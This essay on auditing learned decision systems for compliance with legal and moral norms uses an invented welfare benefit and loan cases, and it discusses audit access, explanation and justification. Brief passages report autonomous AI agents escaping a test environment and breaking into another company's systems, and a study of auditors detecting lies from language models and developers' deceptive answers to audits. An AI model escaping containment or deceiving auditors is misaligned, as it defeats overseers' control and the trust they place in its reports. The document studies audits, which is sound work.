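# Checking whether a learned decision system complies with norms, and what explanations that requires

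## Learned decision systems, norms and the evidence a checker can have

A learned decision system is a computer system whose rule for turning inputs into decisions comes from data. A programmer writes a procedure that adjusts the system until it reproduces a set of examples, but nobody writes the decision rule itself. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that automated systems already help to approve loans, settle welfare claims, pick taxpayers for audit and grant visas. A growing share of such systems learn their rules.

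Most of these decisions are subject to norms. A norm is a standard that requires, forbids or permits something, and it may come from law, morality or an institution such as a bank or a university. Examples include a statute that fixes who is entitled to a benefit and a ban on taking an applicant's ethnicity into account. When a human official makes a decision, people can check whether the official complied with the norm by reading the file, questioning the official or appealing. Legislators and courts developed these methods for human decision-makers, and Kroll and colleagues argue that the methods often fail when computers make the decisions.

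### A benefit with six conditions

A small invented example makes the problem easier to see. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, made up a welfare benefit for pensioners that helps with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital, because he wanted to know what neural networks would learn from cases decided under it. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, later wrote the rule out in logic. A claimant is entitled if and only if he or she

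1. is of pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man;
2. has paid at least four of the last five contributions;
3. is the patient's spouse;
4. is not absent from the United Kingdom;
5. has capital of no more than £3,000;
6. lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

Twelve facts about a claimant settle the matter: age, sex, the five contributions, marriage to the patient, absence, capital, type of patient and distance. Some of them count on their own. Too much capital rules a claimant out whatever else is true. Others matter only in combination. A woman of 62 who meets the other five conditions gets the benefit and a man of 62 with the same file does not, yet at 50 or at 70 sex makes no difference. Living 30 miles away helps the spouse of an in-patient and defeats the claim of an out-patient's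 spouse. (As social policy the sixth condition is peculiar. Bench-Capon chose his conditions to represent types that turn up in law.)

Even here the wording and the formula differ at one point. A claimant with exactly £3,000 meets the condition as worded but fails it under Steging and colleagues' formula, which requires less than £3,000. Anyone who checks a system against the rule has to decide which version applies.

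The example is convenient because the right answer is known for every possible claimant, which is rare in real law. But the twelve facts about a claimant can combine in about 52 billion ways if age and distance run from 0 to 100 and capital from 0 to 10,000, all in whole numbers.

### How a system learns a rule from cases

Here *x* stands for the facts of a case and *y* for the decision, which is 1 for "grant" and 0 for "refuse". A decision function *f* assigns a decision *f(x)* to every possible *x*. In a hand-written system, a programmer defines *f* by typing in the six conditions. The legal expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s worked this way. According to *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), they did well where the law set bright-line tests, such as twenty weeks of employment, and failed where it required judgement under uncertainty.

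Learning starts from the other end, with a set of *n* cases that already carry decisions: (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ). These are the labelled cases, or training data. The developer picks a family of functions *f*_θ, whose members differ only in a list of adjustable numbers θ, the parameters. The developer also picks a loss *L*, which measures how far a given output is from the label. Training then searches for the θ that makes the average loss small:

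(1/*n*) · [ *L*(*f*_θ(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + *L*(*f*_θ(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ) ]

The resulting function is the system's decision function. In *Interrogating the Black Box*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves (2021) similarly define a learning system as a function from inputs to outputs that is optimal for a particular data set by some chosen standard.

In a neural network, the kind of model Bench-Capon used, the parameters are weights on the links between layers of simple units, plus a bias for each unit. The facts of a case enter at the first layer, each layer passes numbers to the next, and the last unit gives the output. If the output differs from the label, the training procedure shifts the weights and biases a little, and it repeats this over the cases until the outputs are close enough to the labels. The method is attractive because, as Bench-Capon remarked, nobody involved needs to understand the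 domain so long as a body of classified examples exists. *The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI* (Sileno, Boer and van Engers, 2018) describes the labels as the word of an "oracle" that the procedure takes to be correct. This reliance on the examples also causes trouble, because training fits the system to past decisions even if they were unlawful.

The training code therefore reveals very little about how the system decides. The same few dozen lines could fit a network to benefit claims, loan applications or photographs of birds. Kroll and colleagues observe that such source code exposes the learning method but not the rule that the method drew from the data. That rule is in the parameters. A small network for the hospital-visit benefit, with twelve inputs, one hidden layer of 24 units and a single output, has 337 parameters, and none has a label such as "pensionable age".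 Someone who has all 337 numbers can compute the decision for any claimant, which is very useful, but cannot read the conditions directly from them.

Rieke, Bogen and Robinson, quoted in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025), find code audits most useful when there is a clearly defined question about how a program operates and a standard to hold it to. For example, an auditor can read the code to check whether the developer removed the ethnicity column before training. The code alone doesn't show what the system does with the remaining columns, because that also depends on the data. Christian Sandvig, quoted in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), suggests that some algorithms may behave badly only with a particular dataset or in a particular application.

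### Norms in the data and norms from outside

Some systems learn from normative data, such as verdicts, past awards or moral judgements. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Delphi, on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, for example that "helping a friend spread fake news" is bad. The judgements came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. On new situations, Delphi's judgements matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time. The researchers published the judgements without vouching for their correctness, so this figure measures agreement with a particular group of people.

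Court decisions are another source. *Vichara* (2026) traces the prediction of judgments from written case descriptions back to 2016. The model in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) takes the state of a lawsuit at each filing and returns a probability for each of three outcomes. Such a forecast becomes a decision only when a court or an agency acts on it.

Other systems learn from data that contains no norm and then have to satisfy one imposed from outside. Aler Tubella and colleagues give the example of a film recommender that learns from viewers' ratings. They impose the policy that a viewer who enters an independent action film by a woman director must get recommendations that span at least ten genres.

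New York City's Local Law 144 is a similar case with more at stake. It bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for disparate impact by sex and by race or ethnicity within the past year (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*). The law applies whatever data the tool learned from. Likewise, a general-purpose language model that assesses benefit claims must apply the criteria in the statute, whatever its training data. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) notes that such a model can produce a plausible assessment from a claimant's file without any guarantee that the reasoning behind it corresponds to those criteria.

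The difference affects what a checker can compare the system with. If the norm exists only in the judged cases, there may be no text to check against. A norm that comes from outside those cases usually has a text, but the system was not trained to follow it. Many systems are in both positions at once. Suppose an agency trains a network on its caseworkers' past decisions about the hospital-visit benefit, and the caseworkers routinely approved men of 63, whom the rule excludes. A network that copies those decisions perfectly also breaks the rule, and its high accuracy on past cases is a sign that it has learned the caseworkers' mistake.

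### What a checker can get hold of

A checker is anyone who wants to establish whether a system complies. Checkers need evidence, and what evidence they can get depends on their access to the system. The usual names for levels of access come from software testing. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) added the term "outside-the-box" for information about how a developer built and deployed the system.

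| Access | What the checker has | For the hospital-visit benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision log | Past inputs and the decisions on them | The file of old claims, each with "grant" or "refuse" |
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the checker's own choosing | The answer for an invented man of 64 who meets every other condition |
| Grey-box | Some internal quantities, such as probabilities | A score of 0.51 or 0.99 behind the same "grant" |
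| White-box | All parameters and intermediate values, and the ability to retrain the model | The 337 numbers, and what each unit does as age varies |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, the developer's own test results | The cases used in training, and who decided them |

A log is often the easiest evidence to obtain, but the checker does not control what it contains. For example, the New York rules require auditors to use historical data where there is enough of it, and forbid them from inferring an applicant's missing sex or ethnicity. An employer may therefore have thousands of applications on file but too little data for a statistically significant result, because few applicants stated their ethnicity. Cen and Alur point out that the rules then allow test data but give no explicit guidance on how to create it.

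Black-box access removes that limit, since the checker can invent the cases. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, mainly because only the trained model determines the system's behaviour. The same training data can yield many different models, depending on the architecture, learning algorithm and settings. The same training procedure can also yield many different models. A checker who sees only the data and the procedure therefore cannot tell which of the possible models is in use. Queries to the trained model provide evidence about that model and can cover situations that have not yet come up.

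Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that queries are too weak a tool. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all (52 billion for a toy benefit), so the outcome depends on which ones the auditor thinks of, and the auditor can miss rare failures. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Cen and Alur grant that black-box access is not enough in every context. In particular, they note that it gives no insight into developers' intentions, which matter in much of American law.

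Cen and Alur write that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, which looks too strong. This holds only if the queried model is the deployed one and the developer passes on its real answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, study a developer who breaks the second condition by answering some queries with the model's response to a different input.

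Their study also gives quantitative evidence on the wider dispute. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far inside the model each auditor could see, how many queries it had and how large it was. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access when the task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, across 1,650 small classifiers. Access to the internals was decisive for catching the substituted answers. The first hidden layer opened to the auditor was crucial for detecting lies by four large language models, but opening further layers was not. These results are lower bounds on auditors' performance, since a better auditor might do more with the same resources, and most of the models were tiny. Still, they make it unlikely that one level of access is right for every norm.

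Training records can show what a system was trained to optimize. Around 2017, one of the objectives in Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, and the company's own data scientists later found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur suggest that an early look at the objective might have made the company justify the choice or drop it. It would not have shown which posts the finished system would promote. At the largest AI companies, useful records also include system logs, approval emails and the threads in which staff escalated a problem, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

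### Who does the checking

The developer can see everything and has an interest in the result. Outsiders see less. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), trusted third-party auditors typically have grey-box access, regulators have grey-box or white-box access, and outside researchers and ordinary users have only black-box access. If the developer hires the auditor, their contract also fixes the scope of the audit. Legislators can give regulators legal powers to demand more. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* argues that equality bodies and data protection authorities should have sufficient powers of investigation and the money to hire technical staff. A court depends largely on what the parties disclose or what it can order them to disclose.

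The person affected by a decision is usually the least able to check whether the system complies with a norm. A refused claimant knows only her own facts and the decision in her case. Even with a full explanation of that decision, she could not tell whether the system treats women worse than men, because she would need to compare decisions about many people.

Developers have reasons to limit what they disclose, such as trade secrets, the privacy of the people in the data and the risk that applicants will game a published rule. Access can be severely restricted even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed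 in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

### The question in two parts

Can anyone with a given level of access to a system establish that it complies with a given norm? Does establishing compliance require an explanation, meaning an account of what produced the decision rather than an argument that the decision was right?

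Sileno and colleagues separate trust from explanation, noting that small children trust their parents without asking for explanations and that a criminal may explain his conduct plainly. People often conflate the two because they assume that nobody can vouch for a system they do not understand. But for the hospital-visit benefit, an official with the six conditions and the complete claim files can recompute every past decision by hand and find the wrong ones without knowing how the network works. A claimant who suspects that the system marked her down for her surname would still learn little from this check if her refusal was correct under the six conditions.

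## Norms about outputs and norms about reasons

The official who recomputes every claim is checking a norm about which decisions are allowed, while the claimant who suspects that her surname counted against her is checking a norm about which facts the system may use.

As before, *x* stands for the facts of a case and *f(x)* for the decision. Let *N(x)* be the set of decisions that the norm permits in case *x*. A system has output compliance if *f(x)* is in *N(x)* for every case *x* that the norm covers. It has process compliance if it also reaches each of these decisions without relying on any ground or step that the norm forbids. The two coincide for norms that place no limit on grounds or steps.

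The meaning of "every case" depends on what the agency wants to know. An agency needs to check only past claims to find out whether it owes anyone a corrected decision. If it wants assurance about next year's claims, it has to consider cases that nobody has submitted yet.

### Kant's merchant and Raz's driver

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a merchant who charges everyone the same price because it is good for business. Kant concludes that the merchant acts in conformity with duty but not from duty. Velleman retells the example with two shopkeepers who both give correct change. One does so to attract customers, while the other would prefer to shortchange them and refrains only because it is forbidden.

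Kant has two reasons for caring about the difference. The first is reliability. He calls conformity without the right ground "contingent and precarious", because a non-moral ground will produce lawful actions now and then but unlawful ones more often. This predicts what the merchant would do in other cases, such as when overcharging a child would lose him no business, and an observer could check the prediction by watching those cases. The second reason is moral worth. The merchant's fair prices have none, even if he never overcharges anybody, and no record of his sales could show whether he acted from duty. Kant himself writes, in the translation that Saylor Academy reproduces, that when people do what duty prescribes it is "always doubtful" whether they do it strictly from duty.

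The legal philosopher Joseph Raz similarly distinguished conforming to a reason from complying with it. Hass (2017), in *The Methods of Normativity*, gives the example of a driver who stops at a red light. She complies with the law if she stops because the law requires it. If she stops because her passenger asked her to, she complies with the passenger's wish and merely conforms to the law.

Raz asked whether anything is wrong with mere conformity, and answered in a 1990 postscript, which Hass quotes, that reasons for action are, "barring special circumstances, merely reasons to conform". Commentators disagree about how much this concedes. Hass finds that Raz wavers in the postscript, and argues that mandatory legal norms must be among the special circumstances if Raz's wider theory is to work. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* reads Raz as favouring compliance in private life too.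 In its example, Aaron visits his grandmother in hospital only because he hopes to run into Michelle, and so fails to show appropriate respect. Hass thinks the demand for compliance is unworkable because it would require people to act on one set of reasons in isolation from all their others, which he doubts human brains can do.

Kant and Raz both ask for more than process compliance, which requires only that a decision not rest on forbidden grounds. Acting from duty in Kant's sense, or complying in Raz's, requires acting on the right ground. A caseworker who ignores surnames out of laziness satisfies a ban on using surnames, but Kant would give her no moral credit for it.

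The closest match to such a ban in Raz's work is the exclusionary reason, which Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, defines as "a reason not to act for certain reasons". Raz (1999), in *Practical Reason and Norms*, analyses a rule as a reason to perform the required act together with an exclusionary reason not to act on some of the competing reasons. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, replies that exclusionary reasons are never needed in deliberation. Even if that is right, legislators and institutions issue norms that exclude certain reasons, and checkers have to deal with them. Hass's objection has less force against a simple ban, because keeping one fact out of a decision, for example by blacking out the surname on a form, is easier than acting on a single reason alone.

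### Five things a norm can constrain

Norms also differ in how much a checker has to examine. The procedural norm in this table is New York City's Local Law 144, and the other four are invented norms for the hospital-visit benefit.

| What the norm constrains | Example | What compliance depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A single output | The agency must refuse anyone with capital above £3,000 | The decision in each case |
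| A relation between cases | Two claimants whose files differ only in surname must get the same decision | Pairs of decisions |
| A rate over a population | The shares of eligible women and eligible men whom the agency refuses may differ by at most two percentage points | All the decisions, and who the claimants are |
| The grounds of a decision | The agency may not count a claimant's ethnicity against her | What produced the decision |
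| The procedure | No employer may use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year | What people did before the decision |

A system can satisfy one type of norm and fail another. If it refuses everybody, it treats like cases alike but wrongs every eligible claimant. If it refuses a random tenth of eligible women and a random tenth of eligible men, it satisfies the norm about rates, although each of those refusals is a mistake. The refusal rates can also diverge while *f* stays the same, if the mix of applicants changes.

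The wording of a norm often doesn't settle its type. "The agency must not discriminate by sex" could concern pairs of cases, rates or grounds, and what a checker can find out depends heavily on which of these it concerns.

### When outputs settle the matter

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, supply a definition that makes the difference precise. They consider an auditor with black-box access to a model, and a score *s* between 0 and 1 that measures how far the model has some property. The property is testable on a set of inputs *X* if, for any two models *h*₁ and *h*₂ in the class under consideration,

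if *h*₁(*x*) = *h*₂(*x*) for all *x* in *X*, then *s*(*h*₁) = *s*(*h*₂).

In words, two models that always give the same answers must get the same score. Two functions on *X* that agree on every input are the same function, so this requirement rules something out only if *h*₁ and *h*₂ are more than functions, such as programs or networks with particular weights. Yadav and colleagues study linear classifiers, among other models. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and answers according to the sign of the total. Doubling all the weights and the constant changes no answer. The property "the weight on sex is below 0.1" is therefore not testable, since a classifier with a weight of 0.06 has it and the doubled version, at 0.12, does not.

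The central argument about outputs and compliance takes five steps.

1. Whether a system complies with a norm is a property of the system, with a score of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". (This assumes a norm precise enough to give an answer.)
2. If the property is testable, any two systems with the same complete table of inputs and outputs get the same verdict.
3. The table therefore fixes the verdict, and outputs settle compliance in principle.
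4. If the property is not testable, at least two systems have the same table and different verdicts.
5. A checker who sees only outputs gets identical evidence about those two systems. Any verdict she gives on both is wrong about one of them, and further queries cannot help because the tables match everywhere.

Step 3 is possible in principle but hard in practice, since the table for the hospital-visit benefit has 52 billion rows. Checking a norm about rates also requires information from outside the table. Yadav and colleagues point out that demographic parity, which requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, depends on the distribution of cases. The checker can test for it after specifying the population.

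The choice of *X* also matters. If the checker has only a log of old claims, *X* contains only those claims, and two systems can give the same outputs for all of them but different outputs for the next one.

Step 4 guarantees only that the checker fails on some pair of systems. Even when a norm is untestable, outputs may still be enough to decide particular cases, as the example about sex below shows.

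Some norms concern how a system is made more than the finished system. Yadav and colleagues class privacy and data deletion as properties of the learning algorithm, which their audits of models cannot check. Suppose a claimant has the right to keep her file out of the training data. If her file made no difference to the final weights, a network trained with it would be identical to one trained without it. Even with white-box access to the finished network, a checker could not tell whether the file had been used, and would need the training records.

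### Three readings of "must not depend on sex"

Bench-Capon's original hospital-visit benefit explicitly violates this norm because pensionable age differs for women and men. Suppose instead that the agency sets the age at 65 for everyone and announces that its decisions must not depend on sex.

On one reading, this is a claim about *f*. Yadav and colleagues call a pair of files that differ only in the entry for sex responsive if the model gives the two files different answers. Their sensitivity score is the probability that a randomly drawn pair of this kind is responsive. They prove that this property is testable. If two models agree on every input, they agree on both files in every pair, so the same pairs are responsive for both. The benefit has about 26 billion pairs that differ only in sex, and one responsive pair is enough to show a violation.

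On another reading, the norm forbids any use of sex in the calculation. Two hypothetical systems, A and B, apply the other five conditions correctly and differ only in how they test capital. Let *c* be the claimant's capital in pounds, and let *w* be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man.

- A passes the claimant if 3000 − *c* ≥ 0.
- B passes the claimant if 3000 − *c* + 0.5*w* ≥ 0.

B allows women an extra 50 pence of capital. If the form accepts only whole pounds, this never changes a decision, because both systems pass everyone at £3,000 and fail everyone at £3,001. A and B therefore have the same table, but B still adds a term for sex whenever it tests a woman's capital. A complies with the norm and B does not, so testing whole-pound inputs cannot show whether a system complies.

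The norm may also be about motive. Suppose the officials in one office choose a low capital limit because they expect it to exclude more women, and the officials in another office choose the same limit to save money. Their systems can be identical, so a checker could not tell the two cases apart from the systems' outputs or internals and would have to look at meeting minutes and emails.

When a norm forbids using sex in the calculation, outputs alone can still establish a violation, but not compliance. If changing only the entry for sex changes the decision, the system has used sex and violated the norm. If no such change ever affects the decision, the checker still cannot conclude that sex played no part, because for any system like A, somebody can build one like B that uses sex and gives the same outputs.

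Kant's worry about reliability is one reason to care about B, even though no claimant ever gets a different decision because of sex. If the agency's form starts to accept pence, B will pass a woman with £3,000.30 and fail a man with the same sum. To that extent, the objection to B is about its outputs on cases outside *X*, which a test could cover if *X* were larger. Yadav and colleagues note that when inputs can take any real value, a linear classifier has responsive pairs for a feature exactly when the weight on that feature is not zero.

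This does not cover a system that adds 0.5*w*, subtracts it two lines later, and agrees with A on every possible input. Anyone who objects to that system must believe that using sex is wrong in itself. The objection seems weak for a sum that cancels out, but it is much stronger for an official who looks up every claimant's ethnicity before deciding each case correctly.

### A lucky clerk and a postcode

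A clerk who decides ten claims by tossing a coin has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting all ten right. If he does, he has output compliance over those ten claims but not over the claims he might face, and a checker can detect the coin tossing by giving him the same files again. The formal definition assumes that a system always gives the same answer to the same input, so for a coin-tossing clerk or a program with a random element, the checker has to compare the probabilities of the answers instead.

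A clerk who consults a horoscope that happens to match the six conditions on every possible file is a harder case, because no test of his decisions will reveal the horoscope. Process compliance always depends on which grounds and steps the norm forbids, so he violates a requirement to decide on the basis of the file but may comply fully with a ban on using sex as a ground.

Proxies raise a different difficulty. Yadav and colleagues describe an auditor who suspects that a lender's model rejects loans by home zip code, which may stand in for race. The data doesn't include race, so she can't test the model by changing it. She can test whether the zip code matters, but that test would prove little for the hospital-visit benefit, because the sixth condition depends on distance, which the agency may calculate from the claimant's postcode.

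A better test would compare otherwise identical files from two postcodes equally far from the hospital. If the decisions differ, the system uses the postcode for something besides distance. The postcode could be acting as a proxy for ethnicity, or its effect could be an accident of the training data, and these pairs of outputs do not show which. It is also unclear whether using a proxy counts as using ethnicity, which depends on what the norm means. A norm that limits the gap in rates between groups, whatever its cause, avoids this question, but checking it requires knowing the claimants' ethnicity.

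### Finite behaviour fits many rules

In the five-step argument, the checker had the whole table. Real checkers see only a finite part of it, and any finite part fits more than one rule. Saul Kripke bases a puzzle on this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Her answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Asked for 68 plus 57, she says 125. A sceptic asks what makes 125 the right answer, given what she meant by "plus" until now. He claims that even if we knew everything about her past behaviour and her mind, no fact about her would settle which rule she was following.

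Philosophers have offered several replies:

- She meant addition because she was disposed to give sums when asked. Kripke objects that her dispositions are finite and include dispositions to make mistakes, so they cannot define the correct answer.
- Kripke's own reply, which he draws from Wittgenstein, gives up the search for such a fact. We are entitled to say that she is adding because her answers agree with those of her community.
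- David Lewis argued that some candidate meanings are more natural than others, and that this favours addition over a rule with an arbitrary exception.
- Paul Boghossian defended the view that facts about meaning are real but do not reduce to facts of any other kind.

For a learned decision system, the puzzle splits into two questions. The appeal to dispositions works rather well for the first, which is what function the network computes. As long as the hardware works, the network's parameters fix an output for every input, including claims that nobody has filed. A log of whole-pound claims fits both A and B, but the parameters determine which one the agency runs.

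A learned system's parameters do not determine which of its outputs are mistakes. Kripke observed that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on what its designer intended, and nobody wrote down the rule a learned system follows. When B approves the claim of a woman with £3,000.30 in capital, it computes its own function correctly. Her claim should fail because the benefit's rules limit capital to £3,000, and that limit comes from outside B. If the norm exists only in past decisions, Kripke's puzzle applies to the norm too, because those decisions fit many norms.

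Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, write that any finite number of observations of a machine that is supposed to behave ethically can be consistent with any number of ethical theories. They also cite Dietrich and List's observation that different theories can recommend the same actions in the same setting for different reasons. In that case, even a complete record of the recommendations would not identify the theory.

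They distinguish two ways for a machine to meet an expectation. An implicit ethical agent meets the expectation because it lacks the ability to violate it. A toaster that electrocutes someone has malfunctioned rather than attempted murder. An explicit ethical agent evaluates actions for itself and may get them wrong. Their example is a floor-cleaning robot that can reason about toddlers on stairs, although its maker cannot guarantee that it will never push one down.

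In the formal version, each choice has three sets of actions: those the machine treats as permitted, those that really are permitted, and those that would count as malfunctions. For an implicit agent, every action the machine treats as permitted really is permitted, and every other action is a malfunction. Every forbidden action is therefore a malfunction. An explicit agent can take at least one forbidden action without malfunctioning, so no machine can be both kinds of agent in the same choice.

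Dyrkolbotn and colleagues argue that verifying an implicit agent means guaranteeing that certain behaviours never occur, while verifying an explicit agent must mean guaranteeing "that certain considerations will always be made". The checker then tests process compliance rather than output compliance. They argue for this because the most important norms are too vague and context-dependent for anyone to list the permitted decisions in advance. This is true of a duty to act reasonably, though not of the six conditions of the hospital-visit benefit.

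Such a guarantee is difficult to obtain. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues want to classify machines from the outside because the machines' internals are too opaque. They propose that people keep refining a theory that predicts a machine's behaviour. By their own argument, a theory that fits the behaviour cannot show that the machine considered what it was required to consider. They partly concede this, saying that judgements based on behaviour alone will remain somewhat arbitrary. A good predictive theory may still be all a regulator needs, but it provides evidence only about outputs.

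### Whether a machine has reasons

Norms about grounds developed for people, who have reasons for what they do, and it is not obvious that a network does. Raz's *Reason, Reasons & Normativity* gives some support for the view that it doesn't. He describes Reason as the general capacity to recognise reasons reflectively and respond to them. In his view, only persons have it, and creatures without rational powers are not accountable for their actions. But he also allows that automatic processes which bypass Reason, such as the hunger that makes animals eat, can reliably produce the appropriate response and often work best. A network that decides claims correctly would be like such a process, because it could always conform to the norm without complying with it in Raz's sense.

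Another of Raz's papers, *Reasons*, defends the thesis that to act with a purpose is to act for what appears to one to be a reason. If a system that plans and pursues goals acts with a purpose, it would have reasons of a kind under this thesis. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal role, could accept this, while anyone who reserves reasons for persons would not. A benefit network with 337 parameters and a language model that writes out a plan before it acts may well differ in whether they have such reasons.

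Process compliance can be checked without settling whether machines have reasons. For a machine, "relying on a ground" can mean that the fact in question, or an internal quantity that carries information about it, contributes to the calculation of the decision. B relies on sex in this sense and A does not. This is a claim about causes, which a checker with white-box access can investigate. The boundary of what counts as reliance is unclear, because many internal quantities carry a little information about ethnicity, and somebody has to decide how much is too much.

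Norms about motive do not translate in this way. A statute may forbid refusing a claimant out of hostility to her sex, but a network with 337 parameters has no hostility. The question is then whether the people who chose the training data, the inputs and the capital limit acted out of hostility, and a checker can ask them about their reasons for those choices.

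## Showing compliance, explaining a decision and justifying it

Someone who asks a bank "Why did you refuse me a loan?" may want to know what led to the refusal, or may want the bank to justify it. The bank can answer whichever question suits it. Neither answer proves that the bank followed the rules, though people can mistake either one for proof.

Showing compliance means establishing that a decision or a system satisfies a given norm, with evidence that a checker can examine. Explaining a decision means saying what produced it. Justifying a decision means saying why it is right, or at least permitted, under the norms that apply.

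### One loan refusal in three versions

Suppose a bank's credit policy requires it to refuse anyone whose monthly debt payments, including those on the new loan, would exceed 35% of their income. The bank may use its judgement for everyone else. The law forbids the bank from counting an applicant's sex against them. A neural network trained on past repayments makes the decisions, and it refuses an applicant called Nadia.

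Nadia earns €2,000 a month and would have to pay €760, or 38% of her income. An auditor establishes from these figures that the policy required the refusal, but he has not looked at the network and does not know why it refused her. If the bank tells Nadia only that her case passed an audit, she has some assurance that the refusal complied with the limit, but no explanation or justification.

Suppose instead that her payments would come to €600, or 30%, and that the bank uses a simple formula to score risk and refuses anyone with 60 points or more. Nadia gets 35 points for her debts, 22 for a short credit history and 5 for being a woman. These points fully explain her refusal, but they also show that the bank broke the law, because a man with the same file would have had 57 points and got the loan.

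In the last version her payments are at 38% again. The network has no data on debts, and it refuses her because she is a woman. A loan officer then opens her file and writes to her that the bank does not lend above 35%. The letter is a sound defence of the refusal, because the policy allowed no other decision. But the limit did not influence the network, and the letter conceals that the bank counted her sex against her.

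*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) gives a harmless example of the same thing. A chess player makes a move because it leaves the board looking balanced, and it happens to be the best move available. The move is justified, but people should not rely on that player's advice for the next one.

### Motivating and normative reasons

Philosophers of action distinguish a motivating reason, which moved somebody to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of an act whether or not anybody acted on it. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, illustrate the difference with John, who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and gives blood so that the transfusion service will test him for it. His wish to find out explains why he gave blood but does not justify doing so, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

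They use the distinction to argue for justification over explanation, roughly as follows.

1. An effective explanation has to supply motivating reasons, while a justification needs only normative ones.
2. Nobody can get at the motivating reasons of a complex model. Post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after training, promise them and deliver rationalisations.
3. People can supply normative reasons by moral argument, without opening the model.
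4. Normative reasons are also what a person needs when a system has decided against her.
5. The right that matters to her is therefore a right to justification.

It is awkward to speak of a machine's motivating reasons, and Babic and colleagues themselves say that machines generally have no readily discernible motivations. The argument still holds if "motivating reason" simply means whatever produced the output.

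Like Sileno and colleagues, they hold that trust doesn't depend on understanding. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it works, because trials support its use and regulators have approved it. Understanding can also destroy trust. Their example is an organ-allocation algorithm that is transparent and otherwise fair but marks patients down for driving a red sports car.

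Suppose the bank explains, accurately, that the network refused Nadia because she had changed address four times in three years. She still cannot tell whether the refusal was right. Address changes are at best a sign of something the bank may care about, such as an unstable income. To justify the refusal, somebody has to argue that this link holds and that a bank is allowed to act on it.

The weak point in Babic and colleagues' argument is the claim that normative reasons are enough on their own. In one of their examples, an algorithm ranks 100 patients waiting for a kidney and puts all 50 white patients, who are in their fifties and in poor health, ahead of all 50 Black patients, who are in their twenties and in good health. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how this could be justifiable, but then consider the possible defence that the order came from coin flips. A fair lottery would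 put all 50 white patients first about once in 10²⁹ draws. Nobody should accept that defence without evidence of how the order was produced, and such evidence is part of an explanation.

The same thing happens in their flu example. A hospital treats the sickest patients first, and a Black patient's chance of refusal is four times a white patient's. The rule may be justified if the white patients are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's test misses sickness in Black patients. Telling which is the case requires finding out what caused the refusals. Babic and colleagues do allow an analysis of the process to form part of a justification, which is sensible but hard to reconcile with step 1.

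### Who has to justify what, and to whom

Nadia might accept the 35% limit and still ask why the bank lets a network decide at all, or why it trained the network only to predict repayment. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, argue that such questions matter most. They start from accountability, in which one party must justify its conduct to another and may face a sanction if the other finds the justification inadequate.

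They compare the usual technical explanation to a crash report given to a driver who wakes up paralysed and asks why she crashed. The report describes the centrifugal force on the wheel hub and the polymers in the car's left side. This may all be true, but she wants Ford to explain why a wheel came off a month after the company serviced the car.

Gillis and Simons's other example is an imaginary Facebook tool that lets users change their recorded sex, race or location and see how their news feed changes. A user might learn that he sees certain posts because he is a white man from Wisconsin who likes cats, but he would not learn why Facebook ranks posts by engagement. They suspect that such tools would distract people from asking why.

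Gillis and Simons conclude that institutions should justify their design choices, mainly to regulators with the information and powers to respond. Isolated individuals are badly placed to do so. Their position is more moderate than that of Babic and colleagues, because they hold that justification itself requires some explanation. They object to explaining the model first and asking afterwards what the explanation is for. A regulator who suspects that the network takes sex into account will need to know something about how it works, whereas one who doubts that the 35% limit is wise may not.

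Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, focus more on the person who receives the decision. For them, a justification offers reasons meant to make the decision acceptable to that person. Their example is also a loan. The lender explains that the applicant's income is below the threshold for covering the instalments. The applicant can then ask who set the threshold and why. The lender justifies the refusal by pointing to a credit policy that is supposed to protect borrowers from risks they cannot bear, with a threshold based on statistical models and regulatory guidelines.

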